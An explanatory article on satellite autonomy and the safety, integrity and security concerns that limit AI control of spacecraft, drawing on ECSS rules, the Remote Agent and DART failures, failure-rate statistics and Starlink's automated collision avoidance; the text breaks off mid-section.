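# Safety, integrity and cyber-physical security as barriers to autonomous AI operation of satellites

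## What satellites decide for themselves, and what can go wrong

Satellite autonomy is the ability of a satellite to operate for a time without instructions from Earth. Every working satellite needs some autonomy because its operators are often out of radio contact and can almost never send anyone to repair it. Most of this autonomy consists of fixed rules that engineers write and test before launch. In recent years, space agencies and universities have also flown artificial intelligence (AI), for example to sort images. Researchers now propose using it for tasks critical to the satellite's survival, such as pointing, manoeuvring and responding to faults. Operators hand over little of that work. They worry that an AI system could wreck the satellite or hit another one (safety), that it could act on wrong data (integrity), and that an attacker could use it against its owner (cyber-physical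 security). People in the field disagree about how much authority AI should have, on board or in ground control rooms, while those worries remain.

### The satellite and the ground

Engineers divide a satellite into a payload and a bus. The payload does the job the satellite was launched to do, such as taking pictures or relaying calls. The bus keeps the satellite powered, pointed, cooled and in contact. Mistakes in the bus are potentially more serious because they can lead to the loss of the satellite, whereas payload mistakes usually result in lost data.

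The ground segment consists of the antennas, networks, software and people that command a satellite and receive its data. It sends the satellite orders, called telecommands, and receives telemetry, which describes the satellite's condition, including temperatures, voltages and the position of each switch.

Satellites in low orbit have only intermittent contact with the ground. A satellite 500 kilometres up circles the Earth in about 95 minutes, and a single ground station can communicate with it for about ten minutes at a time, called a ground pass, on a few of those orbits each day. An operator with one station therefore learns of most events only at the next pass. More stations or relay satellites shorten the wait.

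How long a satellite must be able to operate alone depends on the mission. European agencies and manufacturers write common engineering rules through the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). Its current rules on the subject, *Space segment operability* (2025), define onboard autonomy as the capability to manage normal or emergency operations without the ground "for a given period of time", and let each project set that period. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends that a satellite in trouble be able to survive at least ten days longer than the longest period in which the Sun blocks the radio link.

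### An ordinary fault, from detection to recovery

The oldest and most important form of autonomy on a satellite is fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), the onboard rules for detecting a fault, confining it and responding. As an invented but ordinary example of how FDIR works under the European rules, suppose a gyroscope, the sensor that measures how fast the satellite is turning, sticks at a false value.

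Onboard software reads the gyroscope several times a second and compares each value with set limits. ECSS forbids FDIR to act on a single sample, because electrical noise or a stray particle can spoil one reading. After perhaps five bad values in a row, the software declares a fault. It can also compare the gyroscope's readings with those of a different instrument, such as a star tracker, which uses a camera to work out the satellite's orientation from the pattern of stars. ECSS requires the detection function to be independent of the control function it monitors, and gives separate sensors as an example.

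Isolation starts with the simplest remedies. The software repeats the command, reads back the unit's settings and waits. If the values stay wrong, it switches to the spare gyroscope and records the original as failed. At this level, the software is not allowed to return to the suspect unit by itself, because it could then alternate endlessly between two faulty units. If the spare works, the mission continues, and at the next pass the operators receive a report of the time, the parameter that left its limits and the switch to the spare.

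If the spare fails too, the fault moves up from the unit to the subsystem and then to the whole satellite. A satellite that cannot measure its own rotation may soon stop pointing its solar panels at the Sun, and it then enters safe mode. It stops the mission, puts the payload in a harmless state, turns the panels to the Sun with whatever sensors remain, keeps its radio on and waits for commands from the ground. Routine software cannot interrupt the switch to safe mode once it has begun. Safe mode also must not depend on old values from the earlier mode, because those values could have caused the fault. ECSS provides a survival mode for a satellite that cannot reach safe mode. In survival mode, the satellite may tumble and respond to the ground only intermittently.

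ECSS requires operators on the ground to control a satellite's return from safe mode. The mission produces nothing until they have read the stored history of events, found the suspect unit, taken it out of use and sent the telecommand that starts the return. The satellite then completes the sequence without further help.

All of this is designed to be predictable. FDIR must leave the satellite in a deterministic configuration, and operators must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off. But the rules cover only the failures that engineers anticipated. For any other failure, the satellite depends on safe mode and operators on the ground.

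### Autonomy is not the same as AI

For routine work, as opposed to faults, ECSS grades autonomy in four levels, illustrated here with a satellite that photographs cities. At E1, operators on the ground run the mission in real time. They switch the camera on during a pass, and the satellite stores only a few commands for safety, such as one that turns off the transmitter afterwards. At E2, the satellite follows a timetable sent from the ground, which might include a picture of Lisbon at 10:42 tomorrow. At E3, it also reacts to events, for example by running a stored procedure that cancels the picture if the battery runs low. At E4, the operators send a goal, such as a cloudless picture of Lisbon by Friday, and onboard software plans how to meet it and replans when the weather changes.

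This scale does not refer to AI. Markova (2022), in *AI in the Context of Space Autonomy*, a brief for the Space Generation Advisory Council, describes autonomy as a characteristic of a system and AI as one approach to increasing it. A satellite can reach E3 with a few hundred if-then rules, and one under real-time control from the ground can carry a neural network that only labels pictures.

Automated collision avoidance does not need machine learning. A conventional program can calculate the risk of a conjunction (a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit), compare it with a threshold and order a manoeuvre. Writers on the subject often blur this kind of automation with AI. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, lists the collision-avoidance workflows of Starlink, the large internet constellation, as a case of AI-enabled autonomy. These workflows are weak evidence that operators will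 let a neural network move a satellite, though they are good evidence that operators will let software do so.

Four kinds of AI matter here, and they carry very different risks.

Planners search possible sequences of actions for one that meets a goal within limits on power, memory and time. Many planners have no learned component. Users can usually inspect the plan before the satellite carries it out.

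Image classifiers are neural networks that label what a camera sees. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, used one to find clouds so that it could discard useless pictures instead of sending them down (Kumar, Elemasetty and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence-powered space systems including launch, space, ground and user segments*). Its successor, Φ-sat-2, has six AI applications, including ones that detect ships and anomalies in wildfires. If such a classifier makes an error, the result is a lost picture, provided that nothing else on the satellite acts on the label.

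Learned controllers are neural networks that turn sensor readings into control commands, and a few have already flown. Engineers usually train them by reinforcement learning: the network tries actions in a simulation, a formula scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the network towards higher scores. Training takes thousands to millions of simulated runs, according to *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026). The finished network is small, typically with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes each. It normally stops learning before flight, so the same input then always gives the same output. Even so, nobody can tell from the network's numbers what it will do in a situation that the simulations left out.

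Language-model agents are programs built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. They can read telemetry and written procedures, call other software and draft telecommands. They are best suited to the ground segment, where the computers are large and the procedures are already in text. An agent there can still affect the satellite, because a telecommand sent from the control room works the same way whether a person or an agent wrote it.

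### From the plan to the thruster

The risk depends on both the kind of AI and where it enters the chain of control, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as a stack of layers. At the top, an operator states what the mission should achieve. A mission planner, traditionally a person, chooses the tasks, and a task-execution layer turns each task into a request for a route or an attitude (orientation). The guidance layer turns this request into waypoints and then into a trajectory, a series of positions or attitudes for the satellite to reach. A low-level controller converts these into thrust or into speeds for the reaction wheels, internal flywheels that turn the satellite one way by spinning the other. The actuators, which are the wheels and thrusters, then move or turn the satellite.

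Information also travels upwards. Sensors measure the result, software compares it with the intended result, and each layer corrects its next command. These loops run continuously, so a small error can grow or die away over many cycles, and testing a single command does not show which will happen.

The table gives a typical decision at each layer. The times are rough orders of magnitude for a satellite in low orbit.

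| Layer | Typical decision | Time available | Worst result of an error | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planning | Which targets to photograph this week, and when to send the pictures down | Hours to days | Lost observations, or a plan that drains the battery | Usually: operators send a new plan |
| Task execution | Start the next task, or skip it because the battery is low | Minutes | A missed task, or a payload that stays on too long | Usually |
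| Guidance | When to fire the thrusters, in which direction and for how long | Hours to days before a conjunction; minutes or less close to another satellite | Collision, with debris that endangers others | Only until the burn starts |
| Attitude control | How fast to spin each reaction wheel | A fraction of a second | Panels off the Sun, antenna off the Earth, then a dead battery | Usually, if safe mode comes in time |
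| Actuators | Open a thruster valve | Milliseconds | Uncontrolled spin, empty tanks, collision | Wheel speed yes, expelled fuel no |

A satellite's fastest decisions are not always its most dangerous. Attitude control leaves no time for a person to approve each command, but its errors are often recoverable, whereas guidance errors can be final even though there may be a whole day to decide. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that researchers began with attitude control because it is safer to test and because training is simpler with three degrees of freedom than with the six of combined motion and rotation. Poor pointing threatens the satellite's power and communications, but they judge that risk manageable compared with the risk of moving the satellite to the wrong place.

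Safe mode accounts for much of the difference between attitude control and orbit control. A satellite that has lost its pointing can suspend its other tasks, turn towards the Sun and wait, but waiting does not take a satellite off a collision course. Orbit control may therefore have no harmless default, because both a wrong manoeuvre and a missed one can create debris.

### Safety, integrity and cyber-physical security

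Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm to people, other spacecraft or the satellite itself. Hobbs and colleagues say that acceptable autonomy must avoid collisions, running out of fuel, structural or thermal damage, and loss of controllability.

Integrity is the degree to which data, software and estimates are correct, and it includes timely warning when they are not. Security engineers and ECSS use a narrower definition, in which data have integrity if nobody has altered or destroyed them without authority. Under that definition, a wrong reading from a broken sensor still has integrity. In navigation, a system must also detect faults quickly and warn its users promptly, according to *Improvement of Anomalous Behavior Detection of GNSS Signal Based on TDNN*. An autonomous satellite needs the broader definition because the user is its own software, and a wrong value does the same damage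 whether or not anyone tampered with it.

Cyber-physical security is protection against attacks that use software, links or sensors to produce physical effects. Its distinguishing feature is an adversary, who can look for a case the engineers missed and make it happen. Markova calls a space system cyber-physical "by its very nature", since its software exists to move, heat and point hardware. ECSS suggests, among other measures, checking that every telecommand comes from the claimed sender and that the sender is authorized to give it.

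A satellite can have safety, integrity or security without the other two. A perfectly secure link will still transmit an operator's mistaken command. A badly trained controller can endanger a satellite even when its data are correct, and a satellite in safe mode with a corrupted clock may be in no danger.

In an accident, however, they overlap. For example, a satellite's software might plan a small burn to avoid a piece of debris, relying on a state estimate (the satellite's own calculation of its position, velocity, attitude and rotation) that puts the satellite several kilometres from its true position. The software then fires the thruster at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction and moves the satellite towards the debris.

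A distant equipment failure could have produced the false position without an attack or a fault in the receiver. Many satellites in low orbit find their position from GPS or similar systems, which depend on precise clocks. *T-RAIM for Precise Orbit Determination in LEO-PNT* examines how a clock fault on one of the higher navigation satellites affects lower satellites that calculate their own orbits from navigation signals. The error spread quickly across all the measurements in the calculation. It could also outlast the fault because the onboard software took a long time to settle again, whereas intervention from the ground could limit the outage to two hours.

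Corrupted data could have done the same. A single energetic particle can change a stored bit, which engineers call a single-event upset. If the software stores a coordinate as a binary whole number of metres, a change in the fifteenth bit from the right shifts the satellite's recorded position by 2¹⁴ metres, or a little over 16 kilometres.

An attacker could also have supplied the position, either by imitating navigation signals with a transmitter or by using a computer in the ground segment to send false orbit data under valid credentials.

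In a near-circular orbit, a short burn along the direction of flight that changes a satellite's speed by Δv shifts it along its track by roughly 3 × Δv × t after a time t. A change of one centimetre per second therefore moves the satellite about 2.6 kilometres after a day. Tiny burns are enough to avoid a collision for this reason, but a tiny burn based on false data can also cause one. Correcting a mistaken burn takes a second burn and more fuel.

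Each of the usual defences covers only part of the problem. Authentication stops forged telecommands but doesn't correct a bad clock. Error-correcting memory repairs changed bits but not data that was already false when it was stored. For dangerous functions, ECSS suggests two independent telecommands, one to arm and one to fire, so that a single stray command can't cause the damage. But the same rules let stored onboard procedures send any command that the ground can send, so a procedure that starts from a false position could send both commands in the correct order.

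Comparing the position with a second measurement catches more kinds of error, because it tests the position itself, regardless of how the error arose. ECSS requires at least two independently obtained measurements of the state of every mission-critical function. The comparison works only if the measurements are independent, because two receivers that use the same faulty clock will agree with each other even though both are wrong.

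### Trusted autonomy and three views of it

In *Artificial Intelligence for Trusted Autonomous Satellite Operations*, Thangavel and colleagues (2024) define such operations as those made possible by improved performance in the safety, integrity and cyber-physical security of satellites and their ground systems, supported by monitoring. They find that most present satellites are autonomous only within a specific set of rules and cases, and that going further requires a new approach to designing both spacecraft and ground systems. They regard AI as essential to going further, partly because it can support integrity by predicting problems as well as reacting to them.

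An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Trusted Autonomous Operations of Distributed Satellite Systems Using Optical Sensors* (Thangavel, Spiller and colleagues, 2023), shows the kind of operation they have in mind. It proposes forty satellites in four orbital planes to watch for wildfires. At present, a satellite that detects an event reports to the ground, and operators then redirect the others. In the proposed system, a neural network would find the fire, the satellite would alert its neighbours by direct radio or laser link, and they would turn their cameras without waiting for the ground. The network's output would have a modest physical effect, since it would move only cameras on their mounts. The team tested the idea in simulation, which cannot establish whether an operator should trust it.

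The 2024 review presents AI as a means to integrity, but Hobbs and colleagues treat the AI controller as the component that needs checking. They describe a "trust gap" in which operators do not trust these systems because they have had too little testing, and will not test them enough because they do not trust them. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025), on a programme of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, defines an autonomous system as one that achieves goals "within delegated and bounded authority" while a person stays "on the loop", supervising and able to step in but not approving each action.

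Views on how much authority to delegate to AI fall into three groups. One group would have people and fixed rules handle every decision that could lose the spacecraft or cause a collision, and limit AI to advice and payload work. Another would delegate more because it believes human operators cannot keep up. *An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy* (Ludwig, Tuohy and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents onboard autonomy as an answer to the "growing limitations" of control from the ground. A third group would let AI act, even on critical functions, but only within limits that an independent mechanism enforces during flight, a technique known as runtime assurance.

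## The case for keeping critical decisions with people and fixed rules

The people responsible for a spacecraft are the most likely to take the cautious view. They include its operators and the mission-assurance engineers who look for potential causes of its loss before launch. They start from the fact that almost nobody can repair a satellite in orbit. Operators can send up new software, but only while the satellite has power and still accepts commands. They can't replace spent propellant or undo a collision. Even Hobbs and colleagues, who want more autonomy, note that trial and error may be acceptable for robots on Earth, but that space leaves much less room for error.

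A collision also harms people who had no say in the risk. When a flat battery disables a satellite, the loss falls mainly on its owner and customers, but fragments from a high-speed collision with another satellite can threaten other operators for years. An owner's willingness to risk its own hardware therefore doesn't address the danger to others.

Waiting for operators on the ground usually does much less harm than losing the satellite. Suppose an AI system could bring a satellite out of safe mode by itself and save three days of work in a five-year mission, or about one six-hundredth of the total. For a new satellite, the AI is worth using only if each use adds less than about a 1-in-600 chance of losing the satellite. The chance must be even smaller if the loss could create debris.

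Engineers who hold this view think people should approve every manoeuvre and recovery when there is time, and fixed rules should handle the rest, because engineers can read a fixed rule and work out beforehand what it will do. Two NASA missions show why they distrust a clean test record.

### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let an AI program called Remote Agent run Deep Space 1, a probe on its way to an asteroid. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program's three parts. A planner turned goals into a timetable of tasks. An executive broke each task into commands and checked that they took effect. A diagnosis module compared sensor readings with a model of the probe's components to identify what had failed, then suggested a repair. Engineers had written all the models by hand, and the program contained no neural network.

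The goals were to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours and to spend an hour a day working out the probe's position from pictures of asteroids. To meet them, Remote Agent commanded the engine, the camera, the navigation and attitude-control systems and a series of power switches. The team also built in a "safety net", a single command that would switch Remote Agent off and could come from the ground or from the probe's ordinary fault protection.

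The team tested it heavily, though mostly on simple simulators. They ran 269 planner tests on workstations and more than 300 tests on fast, low-fidelity machines, and repeated both sets for six software releases. The realistic testbeds ran no faster than real time, and other teams needed them too. The team ran two tests of the final release on the most realistic testbed.

Remote Agent took control on 17 May. It made a plan, coped with a simulated fault in the camera switch, photographed asteroids and started the engine. At about seven the next morning, operators saw that it had not stopped the engine on schedule. The executive had frozen, although the probe was healthy. The team gathered what information they could and ended the run, having met about 70% of their objectives.

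Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain the error in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. Two tasks in the program took turns waking each other with signals. Before going to sleep, one task compared two counts to check that it had not missed a signal. The counts matched, but a new signal arrived in the instant between the check and the sleep. The task then slept, waiting for a signal that had already come, while the other task waited for it to reply. Programmers call this a deadlock. They normally prevent it by making the check and the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt, but here they had left that protection out.

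The deadlock required a rare coincidence of timing. It had not occurred in thousands of opportunities on the ground, or in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. The timing also depends on what else the computer is doing, so more hours on the same testbed might not have produced the deadlock.

In 1997, a NASA group had examined part of the executive with a model checker, a program that works through every possible order of events in a simplified model of the software. The group took about 12 person-weeks to reduce some 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and each check then took 20 seconds or less. The checks exposed five errors, one of which had exactly the form of the deadlock that later occurred in flight. But the programmers had not yet written the code that would fail in flight, and nobody later checked the part of the executive that contained it.

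After the failure, the group gave itself a weekend to find the error without help from the team that had diagnosed it. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines, others modelled them, and by Sunday morning the model checker had reported the deadlock. However, the group already knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997.

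Remote Agent's team had meanwhile written a fix for the deadlock. The managers of Deep Space 1 refused to send it to the probe because it had had too little testing, and they judged that the deadlock was unlikely to recur. They allowed a new six-hour run without the fix, and on 21 May that run met the remaining objectives. During the run, a lost message left Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state, which happened to do no harm.

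Caution can be a reason to fly with a known error, because every correction changes software that has already passed its tests. In the months before the flight, a board reviewed 66 proposed changes to Remote Agent and rejected 18, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to keep an error and avoid the circumstances that would trigger it.

The Remote Agent failure applies only partly to learned controllers. The mistake was in ordinary code, and a program that runs a neural network could freeze in the same way, but the episode is not evidence about whether a network would choose good commands. It does show that a rare condition can go undetected despite a long clean record. Formal verification, the remedy that worked here, is also much weaker for networks, since Hobbs and colleagues report that it can handle them only for small problems over short times. However, the failure did very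 little harm to the mission, because people could switch Remote Agent off.

### DART

NASA launched DART (the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, not the later asteroid mission) on 15 April 2005. The spacecraft was to approach MUBLCOM, an older communications satellite, and manoeuvre around it for a day. It could not receive commands from the ground, because its designers thought this suited a demonstration of autonomy. In less than 11 hours it had used up most of its manoeuvring fuel and hit MUBLCOM. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains how this happened.

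DART's problems began with its software's estimate of the spacecraft's position and speed. The software continually compared this estimate with measurements, and when the two differed too much, it discarded the estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver. That receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, which adds up to roughly 100 metres in three minutes. Each new estimate therefore drifted away from the measurements too, and the software reset about every three minutes for the whole mission.

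Late in development, the team lowered the gain, which controls how strongly each measurement corrects the estimate. Under pressure to keep the launch date, they never properly tested the change. When investigators reviewed the test data, they found that the original gain would have stopped the string of resets.

Ground testing missed the bad velocity because the simulated receiver always gave a perfect one. The real receiver's error was a known bug, but nobody corrected it because most of the team believed that nothing used the velocity output. The reset logic had begun using that output after an inadequately documented change. The team's failure analysis also covered navigation components that stopped working, but not ones that kept working and gave wrong numbers.

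Because its position estimate was wrong, DART repeatedly fired its thrusters to correct its path. Operators saw that it was burning too much fuel but could not intervene.

The same errors then spoiled the approach. DART carried a laser sensor that could measure the distance to MUBLCOM at close range, but the software would start using this capability only after the spacecraft had flown through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the target. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres. From then on, it steered towards MUBLCOM using sensor readings that gave the satellite's direction with increasing accuracy but not its distance.

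DART had a collision-avoidance function, but it relied on the same navigation data. It activated 83 seconds before impact and had no useful effect. At impact, DART was closing at 1.5 metres per second, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating. Both spacecraft survived the low-speed collision, but the $110 million mission met none of its 14 objectives for close operations.

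Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, told reporters that "There was not one single cause" and that the failure would not have happened if any one of the contributing faults had been absent (SpaceNews, 2006). One good test might therefore have saved the mission, but none of the several reviews and tests that could have prevented the failure did so.

DART strongly supports keeping people in control, but it complicates the case for fixed rules because the spacecraft ran on them. Its software was largely a timed sequence of commands, adapted from a launch rocket, and NASA found that it could not adjust to inputs its designers had not expected. Operators noticed the navigation problem before the final approach. With a command link, they would probably have had a chance to call off the approach.

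The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind carry collision sensing "completely independent of the spacecraft's primary navigation sensors". They did not conclude that spacecraft should avoid approaching each other autonomously. NASA's Office of Safety and Mission Assurance blamed a failure to follow existing engineering standards.

A learned controller would have been just as exposed to the false position. If engineers had trained it in DART's simulator, its training would not have included a receiver with a biased velocity, and nobody could say how it would respond to one. A failure would also have been harder to investigate, because a network's behaviour depends on thousands of numbers with no individual meaning. DART's investigators could restore one number, the gain, and see the fault disappear. This difference is a reason for extra caution with networks, but the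 DART case is not evidence that they would fail more often than the software it carried.

### How many clean trials are enough

Behind both cases lies a question of statistics: how much does a run of successes prove? Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at the 95% level is the one for which this probability is 5%:

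(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

After 100 manoeuvres without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. An operator needs about 30,000 failure-free manoeuvres to support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000. If one of them fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000. Even demonstrating the 1-in-600 threshold for automatic recovery from safe mode would take 1,800 recoveries without a failure, far more than any single satellite will provide.

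This argument applies most strongly to single, expensive spacecraft, because the time needed to accumulate 30,000 manoeuvres depends on the size of the fleet. One satellite that manoeuvres every week would need 577 years, while a constellation of 1,000 satellites manoeuvring at the same rate would need 30 weeks.

The rule also requires independent trials and a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. A software update can change that probability, so strictly the count starts again. Satellites that share a flaw may all fail on the same day, so their trials are not fully independent. Ground trials count only if the test conditions resemble those in orbit. Three thousand clean ground trials would have put the upper bound on the probability of Remote Agent's deadlock at 1 in 1,000, yet the deadlock occurred within a day of flight. A million simulated approaches with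 a perfect receiver would not have tested the receiver DART carried.

One fair objection to using this argument against AI alone is that operators have not run 30,000 trials of their fixed rules either. They accept those rules because engineers can read them, trace each branch and analyse what follows. The argument therefore depends on how much engineers can learn about a neural network without trials. The less they can learn by inspection or proof, the more trials they need.

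### The trust gap

Trials in orbit are scarce partly because operators want evidence before they lend their satellites for testing. Only flight can provide evidence from fully real conditions, so the trust gap, which Hobbs and colleagues call the fundamental barrier to adoption, persists.

Operators learn little from customary testing about how a controller would behave in operation. Hobbs and colleagues say that such testing mainly checks whether code runs correctly on the flight computer, often by feeding it pre-recorded data. When the data is pre-recorded, the controller's command has no effect on the next reading it receives, so an error that would grow over many cycles cannot build up during the test.

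The operators of the probe that carried Remote Agent were least comfortable with its planner, so the researchers ran an identical planner on the ground to predict what the onboard one would do. Shortly after the flight began, the onboard planner started to search much longer than the one on the ground had. The cause was a harmless difference between the asteroid target files on the probe and on the ground. But the longer search alarmed the researchers too, and Bernard and colleagues call their own discomfort "a surprising mirror of the objections of the critics of autonomy".

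The managers did hand over control of the probe, at least for a few days. An unrelated spacecraft fault used up part of the experiment's three-week slot, and preparations for the asteroid encounter took more, leaving one week. The project then agreed to skip a 12-hour confidence-building trial and go straight to the main experiment. Bernard and colleagues attribute that decision to confidence gained from ground testing. The safety net presumably helped too, since it let the managers take back control.

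Cautious engineers can reply that the trust gap is a correct response to limited evidence, and that trust should grow only as fast as the evidence does. This is reasonable as long as they allow some trials, because an operator who requires flight experience but refuses every flight has imposed a permanent ban on autonomy.

### Simulation, cheap satellites and human error

Simulation is the most obvious source of extra trials. Before testing a learned pointing controller in orbit, Hobbs and colleagues ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with control hardware connected. The processor tests exposed an error in the calculation of pointing commands and showed that the controller was sending commands too often for the spacecraft to settle between them. Simulation can find mistakes cheaply, but it supports a claim about failure rates only for conditions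 that the simulator reproduces. Even if all 18 of the more realistic tests had passed, the failure rate from problems that appear only on real equipment could still have been as high as about one in six. Flight tests in 2025 and 2026 have begun to show how closely simulators match conditions in orbit.

Cheap satellites are a second source of evidence. Hobbs and colleagues flew their controller on a CubeSat, a small standardised satellite whose loss an owner can more easily afford. This works well for testing pointing, where a failure usually harms nobody else and the satellite can recover through safe mode. It works much less well for manoeuvres, because even a cheap satellite can do serious damage in a collision. A ten-kilogram satellite that hits another object at 10 kilometres per second carries about 500 megajoules, the energy of some 120 kilograms of TNT. DART and MUBLCOM survived their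 collision only because they touched at walking pace. A satellite's low price can justify risks to its owner, but not to everyone else in orbit. Success on a small satellite is also only partial evidence about a large one with different wheels, sensors and fuel.

The strongest objection to the cautious view is that human control also fails. Operators send wrong commands, and human mistakes on the ground contributed to the loss of the Japanese telescope Hitomi in 2016. People also made every design error in DART and left out the protection that would have prevented Remote Agent's deadlock. Comparing AI with a flawless operator therefore makes no sense.

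Human error alone does not justify handing a decision to AI, because the designers of AI systems make mistakes too. An operator who doubts a command can often stop, ask a colleague and wait for the next pass. The objection that people make mistakes is strongest when operators cannot pause, either because they must decide within minutes or because their team has too many satellites to give each warning proper attention.

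## The case for giving satellites more authority

Some engineers and operators argue that withholding authority from a satellite is also a risk. A satellite that has to wait for a person's command may stay on a collision course, or pass over a wildfire before anyone instructs it to observe the fire. One operator can watch a few satellites closely but not several thousand. Radio contact is intermittent, and an enemy may jam it in a conflict, so a satellite that depends on the ground can do little until contact returns.

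Collision avoidance is a good test of this argument because it involves firing thrusters to a deadline and can affect other operators' satellites. One company has automated it on a very large scale.

### From a radar track to a burn

Collision avoidance starts with tracking. Software turns repeated radar and telescope observations of an object into an orbit, then projects that orbit forward, allowing for gravity, sunlight and air drag. This produces an ephemeris, a table of the object's predicted positions over the next few days. It comes with a covariance, a set of numbers that describes how large the errors in those positions might be and in which directions. In low orbit the error is usually largest along the direction of flight, because drag depends on the density of the upper atmosphere, which is hard to forecast.

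The US military's 19th Space Defense Squadron compares these trajectories every eight hours to look for conjunctions. When it finds one, it issues a conjunction data message with the time of closest approach, the predicted miss distance and the uncertainty for both objects.

The next step is to calculate the probability of a collision. Two objects in low orbit usually pass each other at several kilometres per second, so software can treat their paths as straight lines and look only at the plane perpendicular to their relative motion. It combines the two uncertainties into one bell-shaped cloud around the predicted miss. It then works out how much of the cloud falls inside a circle of radius R, where R is the radius of one object plus that of the other. If the cloud has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, and σ is much larger than R, the probability for a predicted miss d is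 about

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Suppose R is 5 metres and the predicted miss is one kilometre. With a σ of 200 metres, the probability of a collision is about 1 in a billion. With a σ of 500 metres, it rises to about 7 in a million. With a σ of 10 kilometres, it falls to about 1 in 8 million, because the other object could be anywhere in a huge area. A low probability can mean that the two objects will miss each other, or that their positions are too uncertain to tell.

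The operator compares the probability with a threshold, typically 1 in 10,000. If the probability is higher, the operator plans a burn, usually a small change of speed along the direction of flight, and checks that the new path doesn't lead to another conjunction. The operator then publishes the new trajectory so that others don't plan around the old one.

Delaying the burn uses more fuel. Moving a satellite the same distance along its track takes three times as much fuel with eight hours' notice as with a day's. But predictions improve as the encounter approaches, and many warnings disappear. A satellite that can decide for itself can wait longer than one that needs a ground pass to receive commands, although it still needs fresh tracking data.

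### A thousand manoeuvres a day

SpaceX operates Starlink, the largest constellation, and reports on it twice a year to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses it. SpaceX (2026) reported 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres by first-generation satellites and 142,015 by second-generation satellites in the six months to 31 May 2026. The total, 207,152, averages 1,138 a day, or one every 76 seconds. TechRider's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025* quotes Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham as saying that most satellites made only a few manoeuvres a year before Starlink.

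SpaceX does not say how much staff time manual review would take, so the figures here are rough estimates. If an engineer spent half an hour checking the data and approving each burn, the work would take 569 hours a day, or 71 eight-hour shifts. At 220 working days per person per year, that would require about 118 people. It would require about 40 people at ten minutes per burn and about 470 at two hours. These estimates exclude the time engineers would spend on warnings they examine and dismiss.

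A company of SpaceX's size could probably pay for that many reviewers. Keeping them attentive would be harder, because warnings arrive day and night and almost all concern encounters that would end harmlessly without a burn. The reviewers might soon approve burns without really looking.

The workload is also partly SpaceX's choice. Its satellites move when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold more than 300 times stricter than the customary one, and SpaceX applies further criteria based on miss distance. A looser threshold would mean far fewer burns, but a large fleet has good reason to be strict. If a fleet ignored 200,000 encounters in half a year, and the average risk in each was 1 in 100,000, its operator should expect two collisions. A single satellite with 20 such encounters a year would face an annual risk of only 1 in 5,000. Automation is partly a response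 to the size of the fleet, and it also makes such a strict threshold practical.

The number of manoeuvres is growing. De Selding reports 144,404 in the six months to May 2025 in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, but warns that comparison with earlier periods is difficult because SpaceX had lowered its threshold. The next six months brought about 149,000. By then the threshold was already 3 in 10 million, TechRider reports, so a stricter threshold probably doesn't explain the latest jump of nearly 40%. The growing number of satellites, both SpaceX's and other operators', is a likelier cause.

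The trigger SpaceX describes compares a calculated probability with a fixed threshold that people chose. Once the probability is known, an engineer could apply the rule by hand. SpaceX's report doesn't mention machine learning, though the company may use learned models somewhere in the process, for example to forecast drag.

The report lists 22 cases in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended, or about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. In 19 of them, predictions of the other object's path were too inaccurate, inconsistent or late. Five of those involved one poorly tracked object with long booms. In the other three, an outage of Space-Track.org, the website through which operators exchange orbital data, kept the warning from reaching the satellite in time. By SpaceX's account, then, none of the 22 failures came from a wrong decision by the onboard software. However, SpaceX classified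 the cases itself, and its count would not include any burn that looked successful only because the data were wrong.

These cases also show how much the satellites still depend on the ground. A Starlink satellite can carry out a burn by itself, but it learns about most other objects from messages sent from Earth. If an enemy jammed the link, the satellite could act on the warnings it already had but would miss new ones.

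SpaceX's report mentions no collision. That is weak evidence of how many collisions the system prevented, because an encounter at the threshold would end safely 9,999,997 times in 10 million even if the satellite did nothing. It is better evidence that the burns themselves are safe. If none of the 207,152 burns caused a collision, then by the rule of three the chance of causing one is below about 1 in 69,000 per burn. The real figure could be higher, because burns by satellites that share software aren't independent trials.

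### When both satellites can move

An avoidance manoeuvre works only if the other satellite moves as expected. Suppose two satellites are on course to collide where their paths cross. If one arrives half a second late, they miss each other by a few kilometres. But if both operators independently delay their satellites by half a second, the satellites still collide.

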